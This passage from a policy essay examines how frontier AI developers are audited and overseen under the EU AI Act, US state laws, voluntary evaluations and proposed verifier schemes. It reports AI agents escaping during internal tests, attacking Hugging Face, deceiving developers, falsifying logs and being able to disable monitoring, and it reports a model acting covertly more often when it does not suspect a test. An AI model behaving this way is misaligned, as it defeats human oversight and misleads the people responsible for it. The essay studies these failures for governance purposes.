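The public may learn little from these powers. Articles 91, 92 and 101 do not require the Commission to publish a company's answers, test results or even a fine, though it announced its fine against X and would probably do so again. Article 78 imposes a duty of confidentiality, which also binds the outside experts. *Recital 167* explains that officials should protect trade secrets, intellectual property and public security, among other things.

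Under the July rules, if the Commission accuses a company of a breach, the company's outside lawyers and technical experts can usually read the whole file, including other firms' secrets, but must not tell the company what they read. Independent researchers could check a model evaluation in the same way, without publishing it, but the rules do not provide for this.

### The first requests

The EU AI Office sent AI companies its first requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, but Borak (2026) had already reported the requests on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

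The AI Office sent questions about copyright and training data to more than 30 companies, and questions about safety to developers of some of the most advanced models. The Commission did not name the recipients at the time, according to AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), relaying a press report, says that the safety questions covered how developers prevent people or other AI systems from stealing a model, what access they give outside evaluators, and how they follow up on the evaluators' recommendations. The Commission may therefore already know more than the public does about how developers treat evaluators.

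Mätzler reports that the requests were titled "Simple request for information". Under Article 91, a provider of a general-purpose model "shall supply" what the Commission asks for, with no exception for simple requests. The title could still suggest that replying was optional, because the Act's separate rules for AI systems let a company decline a simple request, as Mondaq explains. The companies all replied, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*.

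In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests. The AI Office had decided that the documents they volunteered about the summer's incidents were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. On 6 November the AI Office sent both companies further questions, asking how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed since.

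These are basic questions to be asking almost four months after Hugging Face announced the attack. The Act obliges companies to report serious incidents, and Virkkunen said both had done so. But she told reporters in Lisbon that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that companies were sometimes unaware of what their own agents were doing. A heavier fine would help with incidents a company has not noticed only if the threat made it monitor its agents better.

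The Act may also not cover the incidents at all, though lawyers dispute this, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* explains that the Act exempts some research, and the agents escaped during internal tests. The Commission could reply that the companies failed to assess the risks of that research. If the Commission loses this argument, a developer could also refuse to answer questions about the tests, because Article 91 covers only information that the Commission needs to judge compliance with the Act.

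Bloomberg's sources expected the Commission to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. The Commission's spokesperson said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The Commission also has few staff for this work. About 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety earlier in the year, according to Agence Europe, and Fortune reported in July that the Commission was adding 38 people.

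### Reporting duties in California and New York

Unlike the EU's information requests, California's SB 53 requires large developers to disclose information without being asked. They must publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks. They must also report each "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services and regularly send it a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from their internal use of their models. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), New York's amended RAISE Act and the Illinois law follow much the same template.

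| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Ordinary deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes, from 1 January 2028 |

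A duty to report could help with a case like the Medicare breach, which the Australian government might never have discovered by itself. But California's SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring also counts, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI would probably have had to report it only if the agents' deception met that standard.

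The reports are exempt from California's public records law, so the state can withhold them without showing that their release would do harm. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary that combines the reports and leaves out the companies' names. Readers could learn from it that incidents had doubled in a year, but not whether one developer was responsible for the increase.

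To protect trade secrets or security, developers may also redact the documents that SB 53 makes them publish. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. They must also keep the unredacted version for five years, so an investigator with a subpoena can ask for it later.

SB 53 prohibits developers from punishing certain employees who warn the authorities about a catastrophic danger, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous channel for internal reports. The main protection covers staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who notices agents on an unauthorised message board while doing other work may not qualify. By contrast, the engineers who reported the sleeping operators at Peach Bottom had a job that involved watching them. The EU has also set up a whistleblower tool that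 lets staff contact the AI Office directly.

The penalties in all three states are small for these companies. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, a $1 million penalty is 0.005% of revenue, and the EU's maximum would be 600 times as large. A bad incident could involve many violations, but a developer that feared for its reputation might still prefer to report late and risk the fines.

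### The Illinois audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws regulating AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Illinois is the first state to require outside audits of frontier developers, and the requirement covers those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). The audit duty begins on 1 January 2028, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*.

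The developer hires the auditor. DLA Piper (2026) says the auditor must be independent and suitably experienced, have access to all necessary materials, and follow the developer's security and confidentiality rules. Carahsoft, a technology vendor, adds that the auditor may have no financial interest in the developer. It is less clear whether an auditor that sells the developer other services, or uses the developer's models for free, would count as independent.

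The law's most important weakness may be that developers set many of the standards they are audited against. According to Carahsoft's summary, the auditor assesses whether the developer has followed its own safety framework. The state decides which subjects the framework must cover. If a framework promises that staff will review every monitoring alert within a week, the auditor can check whether they did, but would have no obvious reason to fail the developer even if a week is too long. PwC had this problem when it tested Facebook against controls that Facebook had chosen.

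Such an audit can still be useful. Before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's on-call staff let the test continue despite a monitoring alert. An auditor who compared staff responses to such alerts with the company's written promises might find that staff often ignored the alerts. A developer can avoid this finding by promising less, but its framework is public, so critics could see the weaker promises.

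According to Cooley (2026), the developer has 30 days after receiving the audit report to publish a high-level summary and a redacted version, and to give the report to the state emergency agency and the attorney general. Officials therefore see both the report and the redacted version, as in the EU's audits of large platforms. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, so a member of the public who thinks the redactions are excessive cannot sue under it.

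The state will also publish a report combining information about incidents, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The report must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Illinois can accept compliance with a federal requirement in place of its own if the federal one is at least as strict, the law firm explains. No federal audit requirement existed when Illinois passed the law.

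### Voluntary audits and government testing

On 29 September 2026 the heads of six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia) signed an accord at the White House. They pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether those systems follow human intentions, and to have "an independent external auditor or evaluator" assess their safety practices, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. The accord is voluntary, so the government cannot use it to demand a document or fine a company that breaks it. Each company can choose an evaluator and negotiate what the evaluator will see, as OpenAI did with Apollo.

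NPR describes how such negotiations tend to go. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models know about biology, agreed on five business days to examine OpenAI's Astra model before its release. It narrowed its evaluation to fit, then got four days. According to AEF-1, a standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that companies "have all the bargaining power" and that only a legal mandate would change this.

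NPR reported that no law yet required outside evaluations. This is consistent with the Illinois law, because an audit can confirm that a company followed its framework without anyone outside the company testing a model. The position in Europe is less clear. Virkkunen says the AI Act obliges developers of very capable models to use outside experts, while NPR calls this a recommendation. The European Commission describes external evaluations as one way for developers to demonstrate compliance under its voluntary code of practice. A developer that refused all outside testing would presumably have to convince the AI Office that its own tests were as good.

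Two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also test models by agreement with developers. In August 2024 the American body, then called the AI Safety Institute, announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after their release. Later that year the two institutes published the results of joint tests on a model from each company. Government testers don't rely on developers for future contracts, and they can draw on classified knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks. But no law obliges developers to give them models, and the agreements don't entitle them to search a company's records after an accident.

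### Should developers choose who checks them?

Several lawmakers want the state to license private, independent verification organisations, which developers would hire to do most of the checking. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would require the largest frontier developers to hire one, according to AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. The verifiers would audit how developers manage risk and report to federal overseers. The bill has supporters in both parties and replaced an earlier draft called the Great American AI Act. Its last reported step was its introduction in the House of Representatives in July 2026.

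California has passed a much milder version. Governor Gavin Newsom approved SB 813 on 9 September, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026), although AI Frontiers lists the bill as failed. By 2028 a state agency must take steps to select and regulate verifiers with expertise in assessing AI risks, and must consult working groups on standards, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The verifiers must be independent and will report every year to the agency and the legislature. But the scheme is voluntary, according to the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, so no developer has to give them access.

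Under an early draft of SB 813, if someone sued over harm caused by a certified model, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the claimant proved otherwise. Later drafts dropped this presumption, and some proposed a state commission to write standards for AI auditors. Those drafts would have taken effect only if the legislature passed AB 1405, a separate bill on registering the auditors, but the final law does not depend on AB 1405. Connecticut offers a weaker legal benefit through a pilot scheme with up to five verifiers, whose certificates will help companies in court without fully protecting them.

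Supporters of licensing argue that private verifiers can keep up with the technology better than an agency can. Gillian Hadfield and Dean Ball have made versions of this argument, which AI Frontiers summarises. They say legislators and officials understand the models less well than the people who build them, and a detailed rule may be out of date by the time it takes effect. A verifier can hire specialists and change its tests when a new danger appears. If several verifiers compete, each has a reason to find better and cheaper methods.

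AI Frontiers objects that a developer would usually choose and pay its verifier. Suppose two licensed verifiers charge the same fee, but the stricter one would delay a new model by three months. If the developer loses $200 million in sales for each month of delay, the stricter verifier would cost it $600 million more. It would choose the lenient one unless its customers, insurers or the courts cared enough about the difference. Verifiers would then compete on leniency as well as on good methods. Developers would have even more reason to choose a lenient verifier if its certificate helped them in court, but few may join a voluntary scheme without some reward.

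The state could threaten to withdraw a lenient verifier's licence, but to detect the leniency it would need staff who can repeat some of the tests and understand the results. The lack of such staff is a large part of the case for private verifiers. Still, an agency needs far fewer experts to recheck a tenth of the work than to do all of it, and the PCAOB already supervises accounting firms in roughly this way. Ball compares his proposal to bank supervision, but banks do not choose their examiners, as AI developers would under his proposal.

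Andrew Freedman, who heads Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for licensed verifiers, told NPR that there are only a few dozen AI evaluation organisations worldwide. If the law made verification compulsory and few organisations qualified, developers would have less power to dictate terms than they have now. But verifiers would also face less competition, so there would be less reason to expect their tests to improve rapidly.

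AI Frontiers would instead require developers to buy liability insurance, so that an insurer that misjudged a risk would lose its own money. This is an advantage over a verifier that earns the same fee whether or not it is right. But if a policy covers $1 billion and an accident could cause $50 billion in damage, the insurer has no financial reason to worry about the other $49 billion. The insurer would also need access to the developer's records to set a sensible premium, and the nuclear insurer's right to see INPO's evaluations was not enough at Peach Bottom.

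More simply, the government could keep the private verifiers but assign them itself, as in the Gujarat experiment, and cover their fees with a levy on developers. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on both nuclear safety and AI evaluation, told NPR that experts good enough for the job will probably have had contact with the companies before. An agency that assigns verifiers would therefore have to decide which past connections to accept, or it may find nobody qualified.

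## What the cases share, and which methods would suit frontier AI

If an agency assigned evaluators to AI developers, the developers could no longer choose their auditors, but they could still withhold records or insist on redactions. The table compares the earlier cases on these and other points.

| Case | Who can compel evidence | Who selects the auditor | Who pays | Who controls the published text | What triggers publication | What withholding can cost | Who checks the auditor |
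|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British statutory inquiry | The chair | A minister | The government | The chair, within any limits the minister sets | The hearing itself, unless it is closed | A £1,000 fine or under a year in prison | The courts |
| American bank supervision | The regulator | The regulator | The regulator, partly from charges on banks | The regulator | A formal order or a costly failure | Up to five years in prison for obstruction | Inspectors general and Congress |
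| INPO's nuclear evaluations | Nobody at INPO | INPO, which the companies run | The companies | INPO | Nothing, though reports have leaked | Pressure from other chief executives, at worst loss of membership | The NRC, to a limited extent |
| PCAOB inspections | The PCAOB | The PCAOB | Listed companies and brokers, through a levy | The PCAOB, subject to SEC review | Every report for faulty audits, a missed repair deadline for faulty quality controls | Loss of registration, or delisting for clients | The SEC |
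| Huawei's laboratory | Nobody | Huawei, under GCHQ's direction | Huawei | A board with Huawei members | The yearly report | No fixed penalty | The NCSC and Ernst & Young |
| Facebook's 2019 order | The FTC | Facebook, with FTC approval | Facebook | The FTC, with advice from Facebook | A freedom of information request | Penalties for breaking the order | The FTC |
| METR's team at OpenAI | Nobody | OpenAI and the team, by agreement | METR's donors, with free use of OpenAI's models | The team, subject to OpenAI's redactions | The agreement | Criticism in the report | Nobody with official powers |
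| METR's embedded team at Anthropic | Nobody | Anthropic | METR's donors, with free use of Anthropic's models | METR, subject to some redactions | METR's decision | Criticism in the report | Nobody with official powers |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission | The Commission | The Commission | The Commission | The Commission's decision | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher | The EU's Court of Justice |

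Only the accounting firms risk having a fault made public because they failed to fix it. In the two METR cases, a developer that withholds evidence risks little more than a critical passage in the report, and no official body checks whether the evaluators did their work well.

### What the comparisons can show

Bank supervision and the inspection of accounting firms are the two most similar cases. Both are American, rely on compelled access, and keep some criticism private at first, but only accounting firms have a deadline to fix faults before that criticism is published. When Silicon Valley Bank failed, its oldest open finding was almost four years old, and no rule would have made it public. The criticism of Deloitte was published, though more than two years after its deadline. A deadline therefore seems to get findings published, but it is less clear whether it gets faults repaired, since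 the PCAOB was still criticising Deloitte's quality controls more than a decade later.

Facebook chose and paid its assessor under both of its FTC orders. PwC's early reports, which assessed controls Facebook had defined, were favourable, but Protiviti found many gaps when it assessed a programme the FTC had defined. At Peach Bottom, INPO's voluntary inspections gave the earlier warning, but closing the plant required the NRC's legal powers.

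The four developers in METR's spring report on AI agents removed almost nothing important to its conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the best evidence from METR's November report on its own research speed. The reports differ mainly in their subject, so how much an evaluator can publish may depend more on the subject's commercial value than on the evaluator's negotiating skill.

None of these pairs is an experiment. Protiviti started work after a scandal and a $5 billion penalty, which may have made everyone more careful. A deadline that is safe for an accounting firm may be dangerous for a bank, because depositors can empty a bank in two days while an accounting firm's clients leave slowly. Only the Gujarat study assigned firms to different systems at random, and it covered factory pollution.

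The cases are also biased toward failures, because failures produce inquiries, lawsuits and documents. Suppose private supervision repairs 95 of every 100 serious faults and public supervision repairs 90. Outsiders can see all 100 public cases but only the five private cases that ended badly, so private supervision appears to fail every time even though it repairs more faults.

### How AI changes the older methods

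An AI developer's records are unusually valuable to outsiders. A description of how a company trained a model could help a rival train a better one, and a working method for bypassing a model's safeguards could help a criminal. In October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reported that developers feared evaluators' staff would take secrets to competitors. The measures under discussion included having a developer's employees watch embedded evaluators work, and barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

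Both measures would weaken methods that work elsewhere. An engineer is less likely to admit a mistake while a colleague is listening. If the ban on working at two developers covered whole organisations, it would rule out an equivalent of the horizontal examinations in which bank examiners put the same questions to several banks. INPO-style peer inspection would be harder still, because the inspection teams include staff from other companies, and few developers would let a rival's engineers read their training records.

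Narrow redaction rights and reading on the developer's premises become more useful. Anthropic can ask METR's embedded team to remove only certain kinds of information, including customers' data, legally privileged material and details of a model's architecture, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which summarises a TechCrunch report. METR can say publicly what kind of material it removed and whether it thought the removal was justified. Reading on the premises matters because attackers target evaluators as well as developers. In August, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key it used for public models and had later probed its public systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but an organisation holding several developers' secrets would be worth attacking again.

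Broad legal demands and complete file reviews become less effective when there are too many records to read. The investigators at OpenAI could not read 1,300 transcripts themselves, and a larger team would not have made much progress either. A surprise search works better, like the one at Huawei's Shanghai office, where officials picked a component and watched engineers look it up. But a search is reliable only if the logs are accurate, and AI agents have already falsified some. METR argues that developers should protect the tools that record agents' behaviour as carefully as other critical security systems.

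Evaluators can at least attack those tools to see whether they work. A METR employee and a Redwood Research employee spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and found new weaknesses. Earlier in the year, a METR employee had found several in a similar exercise at Anthropic. Bank examiners likewise check a bank's controls before they rely on its results. Such checks matter more when nobody could read the underlying records.

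Models also change faster than most audits can follow. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 estimate that a major model appears roughly every 110 days. At that rate, three would appear during the year an accounting firm gets to repair a fault, and six between INPO's visits to a plant. Gomez and colleagues expect findings about a model to go out of date fastest, those about the systems around it more slowly, and those about who makes decisions most slowly.

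Resident examiners therefore suit fast-changing AI systems better than periodic visits do. The approach of Huawei's Oversight Board also suits them, because it directed most of its criticism at how the company worked, and bad working practices can outlast many versions of a product. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an audit's conclusion should lapse automatically when the model or its safeguards change significantly.

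Unlike a reactor, but like the people who operate one, an AI model can to some extent tell when it is being inspected. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the nonprofit AVERI, describes an experiment that measured how often OpenAI's o3 model acted covertly. When researchers deleted the parts of the model's written reasoning in which it considered that it might be in a test, the rate rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. In a separate comparison, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such reasoning.

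On the first pair of figures, an ordinary test would have found little more than half of the misbehaviour that appeared once the model no longer suspected a test. OpenAI has released many models since o3, so we can infer little about current ones from the exact rates. But the result is a reason to rely less on any method that uses staged tests. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to know whether results hold outside the settings that evaluators try. Records of ordinary work become more valuable, because a model doing a routine task for an engineer has less reason to suspect a test. Insiders also become more valuable, as at Peach Bottom.

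The shortage of qualified evaluators makes independence harder to protect. In financial auditing, a common warning sign is one client supplying more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees. An evaluator whose only clients were six frontier developers paying equal amounts would get about 17% of its fees from each. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher threshold. A rule like the EU's ten-year limit on auditing the same platform would also be hard to apply, because a developer might have no other suitable evaluator to switch to.

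Evaluators who take no fees can still depend on companies for access. California Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said evaluators tell her they watch what they say because they hope companies will "let us back in", according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard, cannot deal with this pressure. He adds that its checks miss recent employment and pending job offers, and that it lets evaluators' donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Donations therefore do not fully solve the problem, even for METR, which raised commitments of about $71 million in six months.

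These conditions make pooled payment more attractive. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants companies and governments to pay into a common fund for evaluators, and Jefferson Public Radio reports that Anthropic has endorsed the idea. She compares the present system to bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could in effect shop for the rating they wanted. With a fund, evaluators would no longer have to worry about losing fees, but they would still have to worry about losing access unless someone other than the developer decided who got it. New evaluators have the most to worry about, because Anthropic told Reuters that it reserves the right to approve their reports while the two sides get to know each other.

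### Five proposals and their weaknesses

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state how much confidence each audit deserves, on a scale of four AI Assurance Levels. Each level gives auditors more access than the one before.

| Level | Length | Access | What the audit could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model through its ordinary interface, its written reasoning and a few internal documents | Any deliberate concealment, and differences between documents and practice |
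| 2, moderate | Months | A partial view of the model's internals, samples of logs, safety documents, records of decisions and interviews across the company | Problems in records nobody sampled, and hidden training runs |
| 3, high | Several years | All models and training data, with authority to examine any system or decision | Sophisticated deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Unannounced inspections, tamper-evident logs and checks on the hardware | Completely new ways of cheating |

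The paper recommends level 1 audits for all frontier AI and level 2 audits soon for the most advanced developers. Its cost estimates are very uncertain: $300,000 to $600,000 for a level 1 audit and about $1 million or more for level 2, while the top levels could cost several million dollars a year. Money is unlikely to be the obstacle, since OpenAI was spending over $500,000 a day on reviewing its agents' past behaviour. In January 2026, the paper suggested that level 3 might be possible by early 2027 and level 4 by late 2027 if serious investment began soon.

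They also want auditors to draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason, which financial auditing standards already allow. An auditor who does this acts like Grossman's sceptical buyer, and the approach works when the auditor knows that the withheld evidence exists. But levels 1 and 2 assume that the company is not actively deceiving the auditor, and deception is what a worried reader most wants to rule out. An honest company and one that had removed its worst records could receive the same "moderate assurance" label. The authors say this openly, but people who see only the label may not know it.

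*The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, by Wills for the research organisation GovAI, proposes that government officials supervise developers. The law would forbid certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer accepted supervision. Supervisors could then read internal documents, sit in on meetings and interview staff. If they found a serious risk, they could delay a release or, in an extreme case, revoke a licence. Wills thinks this suits AI because officials could learn about the technology before intervening, without having to write detailed rules now.

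The obvious objection is that Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had these kinds of powers and found many of the problems, but still acted too late. Wills accepts that supervisors may defer to the industry, especially when it pays far more than the government does, and that they may use their discretion unfairly or become a target for hackers. He argues that careful design and good recruitment can contain these risks. A law could also remove some discretion, as Congress did when it fixed the deadline for delisting Chinese companies.

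*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, proposes a way to let evaluators in safely. It draws on consultations with 39 experts and presents a matrix of six types of access and seven security risks. The types of access range from sending a model questions to inspecting its internals and the computers it runs on. The risks include theft of the model, stolen passwords and access that continues after the evaluation ends. The matrix rates how severe each risk is for each type of access, and the paper lists precautions and whether the developer or the evaluator should take them. A developer could then answer a request for deeper access with a list of precautions instead of a refusal.

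Google supported the project, and the framework does not cover government regulators. Under its principles of "least privilege" and "need-to-know", evaluators get only what their task requires. But auditors often learn what their task requires only after they have started looking, as the people investigating the Post Office found. Applied strictly, the framework could give a developer a respectable reason to deny an evaluator the records that nobody had thought to request.

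Apollo Research argues that evaluators need access to a model's internal activity because its words may not reveal that it suspects a test. When Anthropic examined this activity in its Mythos Preview model, it found unspoken signs of such suspicion 6.5% of the time, but explicit mentions only 0.8% of the time. Apollo also wants evaluators to have the model's unedited reasoning, versions with fewer safeguards and the ability to train a copy further. If a developer has a way to make the model treat a test as real, its evaluators should get that too. In general, they should have the same access as the developer's own testers unless the developer can show that they do not need it.

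The weak point is interpreting the results. A newer Anthropic method found signs of unspoken suspicion 16% of the time, though this figure and the earlier one may not come from comparable tests. Nobody has a correct answer to check either figure against, and an evaluator using the developer's tools would inherit their mistakes. An evaluator also couldn't learn from deep access to a model who approved a risky test. Apollo sells evaluations and would benefit from better access, but the o3 experiment supports its argument regardless of its motives, because the researchers had to edit the model's reasoning to detect the difference.

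Internal audit is the least dramatic proposal. Gomez and colleagues describe a team inside the developer that reports to the board and is meant to have unrestricted access to information. They favour a permanent head of audit who brings in outside specialists, because then only employees need to see the most secret material. The team could check routine matters that outside evaluators rarely examine, such as whether staff follow the procedure for stopping a dangerous test.

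Members of an internal audit team still work for the company they audit, and Brundage and colleagues do not think such teams are independent enough to reassure outsiders on their own. Silicon Valley Bank had internal auditors, and examiners urgently criticised their work ten months before the bank failed. An internal audit team may help an outside auditor mainly by producing reports. An internal audit report lists known faults and has a predictable name, so an investigator can demand it without knowing what it contains. Managers who expect such a demand may prefer their auditors to put less in writing.

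### A report with a deadline

These proposals could be combined with the PCAOB's method of publishing a criticism if the firm doesn't fix the fault. Suppose an evaluator finds that a developer's agents can switch off monitoring on some of its internal systems. The dates and periods below are invented.

| Date | Step | Who decides | What the developer could still withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | An agency assigns the evaluator and pays it from a levy on all developers | The agency | Nothing yet |
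| January and February | The evaluator examines systems, records and staff, and the agency can compel anything refused | The evaluator | Records the evaluator has not heard of, legally privileged papers and anything nobody wrote down |
| 1 March | The evaluator sends the developer a draft that lists each risk | The evaluator | Facts that would make a risk look worse |
| 15 March | After corrections, the full text goes to the agency, which gives the developer 60 days to repair each risk | The evaluator for the text, the agency for the deadline | Supporting evidence that stays on the developer's premises, if it alters or deletes it |
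| 14 April | A redacted version appears, with every removal marked | The developer proposes removals and the agency rules on them | Whatever the agency accepts as secret or dangerous |
| 14 May | The developer declares the repair finished, and a different evaluator tests it | The agency, after reading the test results | Failures that the test does not provoke |
| 28 May | If the repair has failed, the agency publishes the finding | The law, with no further vote | Technical details that would help an attacker |

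The agency would rule on redactions and receive the developer's objections to the draft, so that its staff could see whether a criticism had disappeared between versions. The period for repair is much shorter than the PCAOB's 12 months because the developer might otherwise replace the model before the deadline. A governance fault, such as unclear authority to stop a test, could reasonably be given a longer period.

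Publication is riskier here than for an accounting firm. If the developer misses the deadline, the monitoring can still be switched off, and a full description might show someone how to do it. Like Huawei's Oversight Board, the agency could publish the general finding without the technical details. For some faults, such as a simple way to get instructions for a biological weapon, even a general description might be dangerous. A threat to publish it would then not be credible, so the agency would need another response, such as ordering the developer to stop using the affected system.

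The developer might also prefer bad publicity to making the repair. If the repair required withdrawing its agents for a month, at a cost of $200 million, and publication would cost only $50 million in lost business, the developer would save $150 million by missing the deadline. If it also faced a one-in-three chance of a $600 million fine, the EU's maximum for a company with $20 billion in annual sales, missing the deadline would cost $250 million on average, and the repair would be cheaper.

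Some of the design already exists in law. Illinois officials will receive both versions of an audit report, and the European Commission can impose large enough fines, but neither has to publish a finding when a developer is late in fixing the problem. If AI developers could show a regulator legally privileged papers on the same terms as American banks, they would lose their best reason for withholding their lawyers' warnings.

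Supporting evidence could stay at the developer if the agency kept a digital fingerprint of each file, a short code calculated from the file's contents that would change if the file did. Hackers who broke into the agency would get only the codes. But a fingerprint proves only that the file has not changed since the evaluator saw it, so it would not reveal whether an agent had falsified a log before then.

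Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to meet a legal requirement, and that assessors then find it harder to win support for deeper changes. A developer could satisfy the agency by fixing only the listed faults, as Huawei did for years. Bauer-Kahan worries more about voluntary tests that companies run for show, and thinks strong legal requirements would prevent them. The design could keep some goodwill by leaving voluntary arrangements like METR's in place alongside the compulsory one, with evaluators free to examine whatever the developer will show them.

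An audit would still depend on what the developer's staff recorded. If an engineer warned a manager in person that agents could disable the monitoring, and nobody wrote it down, evaluators would find no record of the warning, and the manager would have little reason to mention it. The agency would need a private channel for the engineer to report it directly, and the law would have to protect her even if safety was not part of her job.
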